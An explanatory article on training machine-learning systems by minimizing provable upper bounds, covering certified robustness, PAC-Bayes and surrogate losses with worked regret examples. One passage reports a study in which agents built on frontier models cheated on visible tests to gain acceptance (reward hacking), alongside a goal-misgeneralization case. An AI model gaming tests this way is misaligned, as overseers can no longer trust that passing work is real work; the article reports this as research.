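# Optimizing provable bounds instead of true objectives

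## What it means to train on a bound

Training a machine-learning system usually means minimizing a measure of how often or how badly it errs. Sometimes designers can't compute the number they care about, so they minimize an upper bound on it, a quantity they can compute and can prove is at least as large. Researchers in statistical learning theory have used this method for decades, those who verify neural networks adopted it in the late 2010s, and some recent proposals for safe AI would apply it to the probability of serious harm.

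A simple example is an image classifier, which takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "the digit 7". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, too slight for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Suppose a designer wants a classifier that resists every change in which no pixel moves by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). There are infinitely many such changes, so trying a million of them without causing an error does not prove that the classifier resists them all.

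Exact methods for finding the worst change exist, but Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) noted in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that these methods could take several hours or longer on a single picture, even for networks with only a few hundred internal units. Training would have to repeat that calculation for picture after picture, every time the network changed. So the researchers computed an upper bound on the damage from the worst change, which is faster to compute, and trained the network to lower that bound.

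### Loss, expected error and certificates

A classifier contains adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, which fix how it turns pixels into a label. Training means changing the parameters step by step so that a *loss* falls. A loss is a number that grades one answer. The plainest version, the 0-1 loss, is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Average the 0-1 loss over every picture the classifier could meet, counting each as often as it turns up, and the result is the *expected error*: the chance of a mistake on the next picture. In symbols,

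$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where θ stands for the parameters, f_θ(x) for the classifier's answer on picture x, y for the correct label, ℓ for the loss and D for the source of the pictures. A designer who worries about tampering wants a harsher version, in which each picture counts at its worst:

$$R_\epsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big],$$

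with x′ ranging over all copies of x in which no pixel differs by more than ε.

An upper bound on this quantity is a function B(θ) that the designer can compute and that never falls below R_ε(θ), or falls below it only with a small, stated probability. The bound is tight if the difference between the two, called the *gap*, is small, and loose if it is large. A bound of 100% on an error rate is vacuous because every error rate satisfies it.

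A *certificate* is the value of a bound for one system, offered as a guarantee about that system. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that mislabelled 4.2% of the unaltered test pictures. Its certificate was 35%, meaning that changing each pixel by at most 0.1 cannot make the network mislabel more than 35% of those pictures. These two figures show only that the true worst-case error rate under such changes is between 4.2% and 35%.

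With a linear classifier, one calculation can prove something about infinitely many changes to a picture. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a picture has three pixels, each of which an attacker can change by at most 0.1, and the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 give the wrong label's lead over the right one. The most damaging change raises the first and third pixels by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which adds 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 to the lead. If the wrong label started 0.5 behind, it is still 0.15 behind after this change, so no allowed change can put it ahead. The gap between the bound and the true worst case is zero here, because an allowed change adds the full 0.35.

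A neural network's effective weights change with the picture, because its internal units switch on and off. To keep the problem manageable, Raghunathan and colleagues let the units switch in any combination, including ones that no actual picture would produce, then loosened the problem again so that a standard optimization method could handle it. The upper bound still holds, but it now allows for attacks that cannot happen, which creates the gap.

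### Two obstacles to minimizing the real thing

Computation is one obstacle. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from ReLUs, a very common kind of unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases to check. They proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known general method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their test networks came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and had 300 ReLUs each, or about 10⁹⁰ cases. Their solver still proved several properties of these networks, because it could ignore many of the ReLUs. That is encouraging for checking a small finished network, but much less so for training, which would need the answer thousands of times.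 Verifiers have improved a great deal since, but in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) still describe hard instances as often infeasible with a reasonable amount of computation.

The other obstacle is ignorance, which faster computers do not remove, because expected error is an average over pictures that nobody has taken yet. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention, from which they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. To be 95% confident, one can only claim a rate below about three failures per million miles. This statistical upper bound depends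 on future miles resembling the test miles. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might start to drive more aggressively around such vehicles once they got used to them, and then the calculation would no longer apply.

Different methods address these obstacles. The 0-1 loss jumps suddenly from 0 to 1, so it doesn't indicate which way a training algorithm should move the parameters. A *surrogate loss* replaces it with a smoother curve that lies on or above it. Most neural classifiers are trained this way, typically with the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. Suitably scaled, the cross-entropy loss never drops below the 0-1 loss.

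A *PAC-Bayes bound* is an upper limit on the average error, on unseen data, of a predictor that draws its parameters at random. The limit holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. It combines the predictor's error on the training examples with a penalty for how far training has moved the distribution of parameters from a prior, which is a distribution the designer chose without looking at those examples.

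*Verification bounds* cap how bad a network's answer could be anywhere in a region of inputs, as with the altered digits. *Certified training* includes such a bound in the loss. The bound most often comes from interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the layers.

*Bounds on harm* cap the probability that an AI system violates a safety specification. The family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI uses such bounds. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a version in which a guardrail blocks an agent's proposed action if the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold under any plausible reading of the specification.

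### Three levels

All of these methods involve three things. The *intended target* is what people want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the digit classifier, that might be the right label on any picture that a person could still read. The *formal target* is the mathematical quantity that stands for the intended target, such as the error rate under the worst change of at most 0.1 per pixel. The third is the *bound*, which is the only one of the three that the training algorithm optimizes directly.

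The formal target can miss part of the intended one. Raghunathan and colleagues say that an "imperceptible" change is hard to define and that a limit per pixel is a commonly used proxy. Shifting a handwritten 7 two pixels to the left leaves it the same 7 to any reader, but it changes many pixels along the edges from black to white, far beyond the limit of 0.1, so the certificate does not cover the shifted image. *Specification risk* is the risk that a system does well on the objective it was given but badly on the intended target. The first argument Dalrymple and colleagues list for taking the dangers of advanced AI seriously is that it is hard to formalize a goal in an open-ended domain without leaving a substantial difference between what the designer specified and what the designer meant.

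There can also be a gap between the formal target and the bound, but this one can be measured. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) places the worst-case loss between two numbers. An actual attack on the network gives a lower bound, since the worst change does at least as much damage as the one the attacker found, and verification gives an upper bound. The gap between the worst-case loss and the upper bound can't be larger than the difference between these two numbers. Better proofs and more computing power can lower the upper bound, but they don't affect specification risk, so a digit classifier with a perfectly tight certificate can still fail on the shifted 7. Specification risk can't be measured in the same way because the true objective exists only in people's minds.

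This scheme overlaps with a better-known one from 2018, in which Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished the ideal specification (the designers' wishes, which correspond to the intended target), the design specification (the blueprint they use to build the system) and the revealed specification (whatever best describes the system's behaviour). *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses the 2018 scheme to define misspecification as the gap between the ideal and design specifications, which is the source of specification risk. But someone who trains on a bound has, in effect, two blueprints, the formal target and the upper bound on it, and the 2018 scheme puts both in one category. A loose bound and a badly chosen formal target would then look like the same kind of mistake, although they need different remedies.

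The revealed specification adds the behaviour of the finished system, which the three levels leave out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and kept following it while visibly accumulating penalties. The reward was correct throughout. A certificate describes the trained system itself, so it limits how far behaviour can stray from the formal target on the inputs it covers. But a bound on average performance with helpful partners would not have ruled out this failure, because it would have remained true while the agent followed the bad partner.

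*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does as separate areas of work. Bounds belong to design and verification.

### Why safety researchers want a ceiling

Training on a bound is appealing partly because the alternatives have failed. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, describe a series of defences against adversarial examples that worked only until someone tried a stronger attack. Other researchers broke many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before the reviews were finished. Most such defences train the network against a particular attack, so the loss they minimize is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and can be far below it. Raghunathan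 and colleagues warn that an optimizer may be drawn to exactly the cases where the gap is large. They point to *gradient masking*, in which training flattens the network's response at the training images, where a simple attack measures the gradient, but leaves steep slopes a short distance away. The simple attack then finds little and the training loss is low, but a better attack can fool the network as easily as before.

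The same thing happens with other kinds of scores. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents built from six frontier models. When the instructions made passing the visible tests sufficient for acceptance, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. These agents were doing tasks, not being trained, but the tests have the same weakness as a training score. They cover only some of what matters, so an agent can pass them without doing the rest.

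A valid upper bound may greatly overstate the risk, but it cannot understate it. An optimizer that drives the bound down to 5% has therefore driven the formal target to 5% or less, however it did so. This guarantee requires both the theorem and the software that computes the bound to be correct. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a popular verifier that, because of a bug, declared networks robust against changes that were provably large enough to fool them. The bug has since been fixed, but certificates that the tool issued earlier for similar properties are worth rechecking.

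Raghunathan and colleagues add that a loose upper bound makes a model look worse than it is, so the optimizer will tend to avoid models for which the bound is loose. They count this as an advantage of upper bounds, and it does help to avoid false confidence. But training may also select a worse model over a better one because the better one's merits are harder to prove. The guarantee therefore leaves open when the system with the smallest bound also does best, or nearly best, on the formal target, and when reducing the bound produces a system that serves the intended target worse than ordinary training would have.

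## How the gap between bound and target steers the choice of model

Write L(m) for the value of the formal target for a model m (lower is better), B(m) for the upper bound on it and g(m) for the gap:

$$B(m) = L(m) + g(m), \qquad g(m) \ge 0.$$

Training on the bound looks for m̂, the model with the smallest B. The designer would rather have m*, the model with the smallest L. No model has a smaller bound than m̂, so

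$$L(\hat m) + g(\hat m) \le L(m^*) + g(m^*),$$

$$L(\hat m) - L(m^*) \le g(m^*) - g(\hat m).$$

The second line rearranges the first. Its left side is the *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen model does on the formal target than the best available model. The regret is at most the best model's gap minus the chosen model's gap.

Only the difference between the two models' gaps matters here. If the bound overstates every model's error by the same amount, this difference is zero and training picks the best model, however large the amount. For example, minimizing a bound that added 300 percentage points to every error rate would still select the best model, even though the bound would be useless as a certificate.

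Regret is never negative, so the inequality also implies that the chosen model's gap is no larger than the best model's. This makes precise a remark by Raghunathan and colleagues that an optimizer tends to avoid models with loose bounds. Training usually stops short of the exact minimum. If it ends with a bound 0.02 above that minimum, the cap on the regret rises by 0.02.

When the gap between B and L varies across models, minimizing B amounts to minimizing L plus a penalty for being hard to bound. The designer didn't choose this penalty, and it may be unrelated to what they want. It makes the better of two models rank worse when that model's gap is larger by more than its advantage in loss. Some variation is harmless. If B is always twice L, for example, the gap varies but the ranking stays the same. The theory of calibrated surrogate losses gives conditions under which minimizing a substitute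 loss also minimizes the true one.

Forecasting a fair coin illustrates the penalty. One model gives heads a probability of 90%, and another gives it 20%. The designer can use either model or a weighted average of their forecasts. Each forecast is scored by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The first model has an expected loss of 1.20 and the second 0.92. Averaging them with weights of 3/7 and 4/7 gives the correct forecast of 50%, which has an expected loss of only 0.69.

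A common upper bound on the loss of an averaged forecast is the average of the separate losses. For the 50% forecast this bound is 1.04, so the gap is 0.35. For the 20% model alone the gap is zero, because there is nothing to average. Its bound of 0.92 is the smallest available, so minimizing the bound picks this model, with a regret of 0.22.

Masegosa (2019) proved in *Learning under Model Misspecification* that a single model always minimizes this kind of bound. That model minimizes the true loss only if no average of models does better. Standard Bayesian learning minimizes a PAC-Bayes version of the bound. Under some technical conditions, it puts all its weight on one model as data accumulate, so more data don't correct the choice when an average would do better.

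### A tighter bound that picks the worse model

Suppose there are only two models, *a* with a true loss of 0.10 and *b* with a true loss of 0.20. A loose bound adds 0.30 to both. A second bound is tighter on both, adding 0.25 to *a* and 0.05 to *b*. This difference could arise if *a* were a network with large weights and *b* a network with small ones, because large weights make the limits on each unit widen quickly from layer to layer.

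| | Model *a* | Model *b* | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | 0.10 | 0.20 | *a* |
| Loose bound | 0.40 | 0.50 | *a* |
| Tighter bound | 0.35 | 0.25 | *b* |

Minimizing the loose bound gives a better model than minimizing the tighter one. The regret inequality holds in both cases. With the loose bound, the gaps differ by 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and the regret is also 0. With the tighter bound, the gaps differ by 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, and the regret is 0.10.

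The designer who switches to the tighter bound gets a better certificate, 0.25 instead of 0.40, on a model that errs twice as often. If one bound is at or below another for every model, its minimum is at or below the other's minimum too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, proved the corresponding result for networks, that with a perfect optimizer a strictly tighter relaxation certifies at least as many inputs. In their experiments, however, tighter relaxations trained networks with fewer certified inputs, which points to a difficulty in the optimization. Such a difficulty cannot explain the higher true loss in the two-model example, where the optimization is perfect.

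### The case for choosing *b*

A designer who will never observe L can argue that *b* is the right choice. Raghunathan and colleagues were in this position with their digit classifier. From the tighter bound alone, the designer knows only that *a* has a loss of at most 0.35 and *b* a loss of at most 0.25. The regret from picking *a* could be as high as 0.35, if *a* has a loss of 0.35 and *b* has none, while the regret from picking *b* is at most 0.25. *b* looks like a mistake in the table's first row only because that row includes numbers the designer doesn't have.

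But designers often know more than the bounds. Suppose the losses are worst-case error rates, and an attack fools *a* on 9% of the pictures and *b* on 19%. Then the loss of *a* is between 0.09 and 0.35, and that of *b* is between 0.19 and 0.25. Either choice could turn out worse than the other by at most 0.16, so a designer who wants to limit the regret no longer has a reason to prefer *b*. Past experience that models like *a* tend to have large gaps would be a reason to choose *a*.

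The critic of the tighter bound assumes that the system's actual performance is what counts and that there is some evidence about it besides the bound. The defender assumes that there is none, or that whoever relies on the system has to plan for the worst case that nobody has ruled out. For example, a hospital that must state a maximum error rate in a contract is in the defender's position.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied a similar choice mathematically. A gambler must pick one of several slot machines using only a record of past payouts. A pessimist subtracts a margin from each machine's average payout, using a larger margin for machines with fewer recorded plays, and picks the machine with the highest result. An optimist adds the margin, and a greedy player ignores it. With suitably chosen margins, all three have the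 same worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor, and no rule is best in every situation. If the machines with long records include a good one, the pessimist will probably find it. If all the machines with long records are bad, the pessimist will pick a bad one, and the optimist will do better by trying a machine with hardly any record.

Pessimism does have an edge when there are many options. If a random subset of k machines has long records, the pessimist's regret guarantee beats the optimist's with probability at least 1 − 1/k. For two machines that is only one half, and Xiao and colleagues found that the two rules had equal chances of being better. So the general case for pessimism is weakest with two candidates and much stronger in training, where the number of candidates is enormous. To justify pessimism outright, Xiao and colleagues had to change the criterion and judge regret relative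 to how hard it is to predict the best machine's payout from the record. People who care about knowing in advance what they will get have a reason to accept that criterion, but those who only want the highest payout may not.

### Errors in one direction and in both

Most scores that people optimize are ordinary proxies, which can be too high or too low. Such a proxy equals L(m) + e(m), where the error e can be negative. The same algebra caps the regret at e(m*) − e(m̂), but the proxy may now understate the chosen model's loss. Optimization makes this likely, because understating a model's loss lowers its score.

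In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse*. In their example, higher values are better, and three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changes the expected disappointment for options one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54. At that distance the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

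Disappointment is different from regret. With three equal options, the disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is zero, because no other choice would have been better. A valid upper bound rules out disappointment but not regret. In the two-model example, the designer who picks *b* expects a loss of at most 0.25 and gets 0.20, so there is no disappointment, but the regret is 0.10.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general inequality that separates the two kinds of error. Restated for losses, it caps the regret at

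$$\min_m \Big( [L(m) - L(m^*)] + e(m) \Big) + \max_m \big( -e(m) \big).$$

The first part is small if there is at least one good model whose loss the proxy doesn't overstate by much. The second part is the largest understatement for any model, so a single candidate among millions can make it large if the proxy badly understates that candidate's loss. An upper bound never understates a loss, so the second part is at most zero, and one good model with a small gap is enough to keep the total small.

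This matters a great deal for systems that learn to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. Buckman and colleagues point out that most realistic tasks have many bad ways of acting and few good ones, and that the record contains little about most of them. An algorithm that ranks them by its raw estimates will probably overrate several bad ones and pick one. A pessimistic algorithm can do well if the record is informative about one good way of acting.

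Buckman and colleagues' analysis of pessimism includes a setting for how much of the uncertainty to subtract, and the best value generally lies between none and all of it. Many practical algorithms use a cruder penalty that grows as the system departs from the behaviour in the record. Buckman and colleagues show that, at high settings, such an algorithm imitates that behaviour, and even unlimited data don't guarantee that it will find the best way of acting. The form of the penalty makes the algorithm favour recorded behaviour, even though its designers wanted high reward.

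An upper bound made by adding a margin to a proxy leads to a better choice of model than the proxy does only if the margin is larger for models whose losses are more uncertain. For example, if a proxy is never wrong by more than 0.1, adding 0.1 to every score gives a valid upper bound with the same minimizer as the proxy. The designer gains only a guarantee about that model.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the two-model example, moving from *a* to *b* lowers the tighter bound from 0.35 to 0.25 but raises the true loss from 0.10 to 0.20. So an upper bound, like any proxy, can stop tracking its target under optimization. Unlike other proxies, though, the bound still limits the true loss, which for *b* cannot exceed 0.25. The formal target places no such limit on the intended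 one, as the example of the shifted 7 illustrates.

### A guarantee for one model or for all of them

This limit needs more care when a bound holds only with high probability. Suppose a designer settles on one classifier and then tests it on n fresh pictures. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result about averages, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L \le \hat L + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

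where L̂ is the error rate on the n pictures. For 100 pictures and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.122.

Now suppose the designer has 1,000 classifiers for a task with two labels, and each guesses by tossing its own coin, so each has a true error of 0.50. For any one classifier, the bound fails only if it gets 37 or fewer of the 100 pictures wrong, which has a probability of about 0.6%. But the chance that the bound fails for at least one of the thousand is about 99.8%, and minimizing the bound finds such a classifier. The luckiest classifier will typically get about 34 pictures wrong. Its supposed 95% certificate is then 0.34 + 0.12 = 0.46, although its true error is 0.50. Hoeffding's inequality is correct for each classifier separately, but it does not cover one that the designer picked because of its results on those same pictures.

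The remedy is a *uniform* bound, which holds for all the candidates at once with the stated probability. The simplest way to get one is to divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the thousand classifiers. The margin becomes √(ln(1000/0.05)/200) = 0.22, and the luckiest classifier's certificate rises to 0.56, which is true. Adding the same margin for every classifier doesn't change which one is chosen. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 0.29 for a million, but a neural network has far more possible settings than that.

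A designer with infinitely many candidates can't divide the chance of failure equally among them. In *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi considered an infinite list of model classes, such as networks of increasing size. Their method takes the model with the lowest training error from each class, computes a high-confidence upper limit on its true error, and adds √(ln k/m) for the kth class, where m measures how much data the estimate rests on. This addition makes the failure probabilities shrink so quickly along the list that their sum is less than twice the probability for a single class.

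The method then picks the model with the lowest total. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for every class, the chosen model's expected loss is at most slightly more than the best loss in that class plus the class's expected penalty. As with the regret inequality, a large penalty can do harm if it falls on the best class, but not if it falls on a bad one.

The extra term also favors classes that come earlier on the list. If the designer judges the models on 100 held-out examples, the term adds nothing for the first class and 0.26 for the thousandth. The designer has to fix the order before looking at the data, so the order is a guess about where the good models are. The prior in a PAC-Bayes bound plays the same role. Because a PAC-Bayes bound includes a penalty for moving away from the prior, it can hold for all distributions over the parameters at once, which is why designers may minimize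 it.

Verification bounds avoid this problem for the pictures they cover, because the proof is about the finished network and holds however the designer arrived at it. For new pictures, a designer can choose a model by any method and then test it on data that played no part in the choice. The simple bound with the margin of 0.122 is then valid again, but only because nobody used it to choose the model.

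### Bounds that touch the target

An older family of methods, *majorization-minimization* (MM), builds a new upper bound at every step so that minimizing the bound never raises the true loss. Each bound equals the true loss at the current model and is at least as large everywhere else, and its minimizer becomes the next model. According to *A Look at the Generalized Heron Problem through the Lens of Majorization-Minimization* (2012), the numerical analysts Ortega and Rheinboldt first stated the principle, and it later became most popular in computational statistics.

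The argument for the regret inequality works for any model in place of m*, including the current one. Because the bound touches the target at the current model, that model's gap is zero, so

$$L(m_{\text{new}}) - L(m_{\text{current}}) \le 0 - g(m_{\text{new}}) \le 0.$$

Each step lowers the target or leaves it unchanged. If training had reached model *a*, an MM bound would be 0.10 at *a* and at least 0.20 at *b*, so training could not switch to *b*.

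In *Incremental Majorization-Minimization Optimization with Application to Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Mairal (2014) analyzed such steps for bounds that also match the target's slope at the current model, and whose gap from the target grows no faster than the square of the distance from that model. If the target is convex (bowl-shaped), the remaining regret falls at least as fast as one over the number of steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so for them the method guarantees only that training approaches a point where no small change gives an immediate improvement. Mairal notes that the principle alone doesn't guarantee a good final solution.

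The bounds that safety researchers train on, such as PAC-Bayes bounds and interval bounds, usually don't equal the true loss even at the current model, so a step that lowers the bound can raise the true loss. Closing the gap at every step would require the exact calculations that the designer used a bound to avoid.

Statisticians met the same difficulty when they fitted models with hidden quantities, such as the true position of an aircraft behind a series of noisy radar readings. The standard algorithm, *expectation-maximization* (EM), alternates between computing the probability of each possible flight path given the readings and adjusting the model's parameters. *The MM Alternative to EM* (Wu and Lange, 2010) describes EM as a special case of MM. The bound touches the target because the probabilities are exact. When computing them exactly takes too much computation, *variational* methods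 use a simplified distribution, for instance one that treats the aircraft's positions at different moments as independent. The bound is still valid, but it no longer touches the target, and the size of the gap depends on the parameters.

Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, calculated the gap's effect on learning in models simple enough to solve by hand. The fitted parameters were systematically wrong because learning favoured values where the gap was smaller. Turner and Sahani also found that a simple approximation, which ignores all the links between time steps, can produce less bias than a more elaborate one that keeps some of them. If the elaborate family of distributions includes the simple one, its bound is at least as tight for every setting of the parameters, but it can still lead to worse parameters if its gap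 varies more from one setting to the next, as the tighter bound's gap did with *a* and *b*.

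## When minimizing a surrogate loss also minimizes the true error

Most classifiers today are trained by minimizing a surrogate loss that overstates their error by a large and uneven amount. This usually still selects a good model when there are two labels, the model is flexible and nobody tampers with the inputs, even though the regret inequality alone doesn't rule out a bad choice. In the early 2000s, statisticians explained why this works, and later research has found where the explanation stops applying.

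### Three surrogates for the 0-1 loss

Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1. The classifier gives each input x a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its answer. Multiplying the score by the correct label y gives the *margin* u = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and large when the score is far on the right side of zero. The 0-1 loss is 1 if u is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. Three common surrogates are

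$$\text{hinge: } \max(0,\,1-u), \qquad \text{logistic: } \log_2(1+e^{-u}), \qquad \text{exponential: } e^{-u}.$$

All three are convex, equal 1 at u = 0 and never drop below the 0-1 loss. The logistic loss is the two-label version of cross-entropy, with a base-2 logarithm to scale it so that it is an upper bound.

If an input's label is +1 with probability 0.7, the expected hinge loss for scores f between −1 and 1 is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 + f) = 1 − 0.4f. The expected loss falls until f reaches 1, then rises. The other two expected losses reach their minimums at smaller scores.

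| Loss | Best score | Expected loss there | Chance of error there | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

All three best scores are positive, so the classifier answers +1. No classifier can do better on this input, because the label is −1 in 30% of cases. The gaps are still large. At any input, the lowest expected hinge loss is exactly twice the lowest possible chance of error, so the gap at the optimum disappears only where the label is certain. A small gap is therefore enough to ensure a good choice, but it isn't necessary. The best score only needs to have the right sign, regardless of the size of the loss there.

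### The condition and the inequality

A surrogate loss is *calibrated* if minimizing its expected value separately at each input also minimizes the chance of error there. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe gave the standard test in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). A convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at u = 0 and its slope there is negative.

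If the label is +1 with probability η, the slope of the expected loss at a score of zero is (2η − 1)φ′(0). When φ′(0) is negative and +1 is the likelier label, this slope is negative, so raising the score slightly above zero lowers the expected loss. Because the loss is convex, no negative score can give a lower value. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses are all convex with φ′(0) < 0.

Minimizing a convex upper bound may not minimize the true error if the bound has a kink at zero. For example, suppose the hinge loss rose twice as steeply for wrong answers, as 1 − 2u when u is negative. At an input whose label is +1 with probability 0.6, a small positive score f would then give an expected loss of 0.6(1 − f) + 0.4(1 + 2f) = 1 + 0.2f, and negative scores would give an even higher loss. The minimum is therefore at a score of zero, which doesn't select either label. The same happens at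 every input whose likelier label has a probability below two thirds.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe also related the two kinds of regret for imperfect minimization. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, restates their result as

$$\Psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \le R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*, \qquad \Psi(t)=\varphi(0)-C^*\!\left(\tfrac{1+t}{2}\right).$$

R(f) − R* is the error regret and the right side is the surrogate regret, both measured against the best of all possible classifiers. C*(η) is the lowest expected surrogate loss at an input whose label is +1 with probability η. At an input where this probability is (1 + t)/2, predicting −1 instead of +1 adds t to the chance of error. For a calibrated convex loss, a score of zero gives the lowest expected surrogate loss there among scores that aren't positive, and that loss is φ(0). So Ψ(t) is the smallest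 surrogate regret that can accompany an error regret of t at a single input.

For the hinge loss, C*(η) is twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, which gives Ψ(t) = t. For the exponential loss, C*(η) is 2√(η(1 − η)), which gives Ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²). If training stops with a surrogate regret of 0.01, the error regret is at most 0.01 with the hinge loss, but it can be as high as √0.0199, or about 0.14, with the exponential loss and about 0.12 with the logistic loss. To guarantee an error regret of 0.01 with the exponential loss, training would have to reduce the surrogate regret to 0.00005.

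The difference comes from inputs whose two labels are nearly equally likely. If the label is +1 with probability 0.55, predicting −1 raises the chance of error by 0.10. It also raises the expected hinge loss by at least 0.10, but it may raise the expected exponential loss by only 0.005, because that loss has a shallow minimum when the odds are close to even. Stopping the optimization a little early can therefore leave many such inputs misclassified.

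If the data contain few such inputs, the guarantee improves. Under *Massart's noise condition*, the probability of the more likely label is at least a fixed amount above one half at every input. In this case, Frank caps the error regret at a constant factor times the surrogate regret. If the more likely label always has a probability of at least 75%, the factor for the exponential loss is about 7.5, so a surrogate regret of 0.01 means an error regret of at most 0.075. If every label is certain, the factor is 1, the same as for the hinge loss.

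### Can a smooth loss avoid the square root?

For small regrets, the cap on error regret for the exponential and logistic losses grows with the square root of the surrogate regret, but smooth losses like these are easier to minimize. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) compares the standard rates for convex problems. After T steps, the remaining surrogate regret is on the order of 1/T for a smooth loss and 1/√T for the hinge loss, whose kink slows methods that follow the slope. The square root of 1/T is 1/√T, so at these rates neither kind of loss has an advantage in error regret.

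*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructed convex, smooth losses for which the error regret is at most a constant times the surrogate regret. Researchers had long assumed that such losses could guarantee only a square-root bound. Mohri and Zhong then found a simpler family with explicit formulas. Their loss is a straight line with a slope of −1 for margins between −1 and 1, joined without kinks to smooth curves on either side. Because of the straight part, a mistake at nearly even odds adds as much surrogate regret as it does under the hinge loss.

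On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Mohri and Zhong deliberately corrupted some training labels and found that their loss beat cross-entropy by 2.6%. The gain is useful but modest, given that their loss removes a square root from the guarantee. The theory compares worst-case guarantees, and cross-entropy can do much better than its guarantee on ordinary data.

### An upper bound that hides the likeliest label

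With three or more labels, a natural extension of the hinge loss stops being calibrated. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer proposed it in 2001. The classifier gives each label a score, and the loss is

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1+\max_{j\ne y}s_j-s_y\Big),$$

where s_y is the correct label's score and the inner maximum is the highest score among the wrong labels. If a wrong label has the highest score, the loss is at least 1, so this is a valid upper bound on the 0-1 loss.

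Take a smudged digit that is a 4 with probability 0.4, a 7 with probability 0.3 and a 9 with probability 0.3. The best answer is 4. Give the 4 a score of t, between 0 and 1, and the other two a score of 0. The loss is 1 − t if the digit is a 4 and 1 + t if it isn't, so the expected loss is

$$0.4(1-t)+0.6(1+t)=1+0.2t.$$

Any lead for the right answer raises the expected loss, and the minimum is at t = 0, where all three labels tie. No other scores do better. If the top label leads the runner-up by d, the loss is at least 1 − d when the top label is correct and at least 1 + d when it isn't. If the top label has probability p, the expected loss is therefore at least 1 + (1 − 2p)d, so when p is below one half, any lead gives a higher expected loss than a tie.

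If the classifier breaks the tie by answering 7, its chance of error is 0.7 instead of 0.6. With more labels, the error can increase much more. Suppose one label has a probability of 0.49 and 51 others have 0.01 each. The scores again tie at the minimum, and choosing one of the 51 gives an error of 0.99 instead of 0.51. Training rarely ends in an exact tie, but when the scores are nearly tied, their order can depend more on accidents of training than on the probabilities.

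The failure disappears once one label has a probability above one half. If the digit is a 4 with probability 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6(1 − t) + 0.4(1 + t) = 1 − 0.2t, which falls as the score for 4 rises above the others. The problem doesn't arise with two labels because one of them always has a probability of at least one half.

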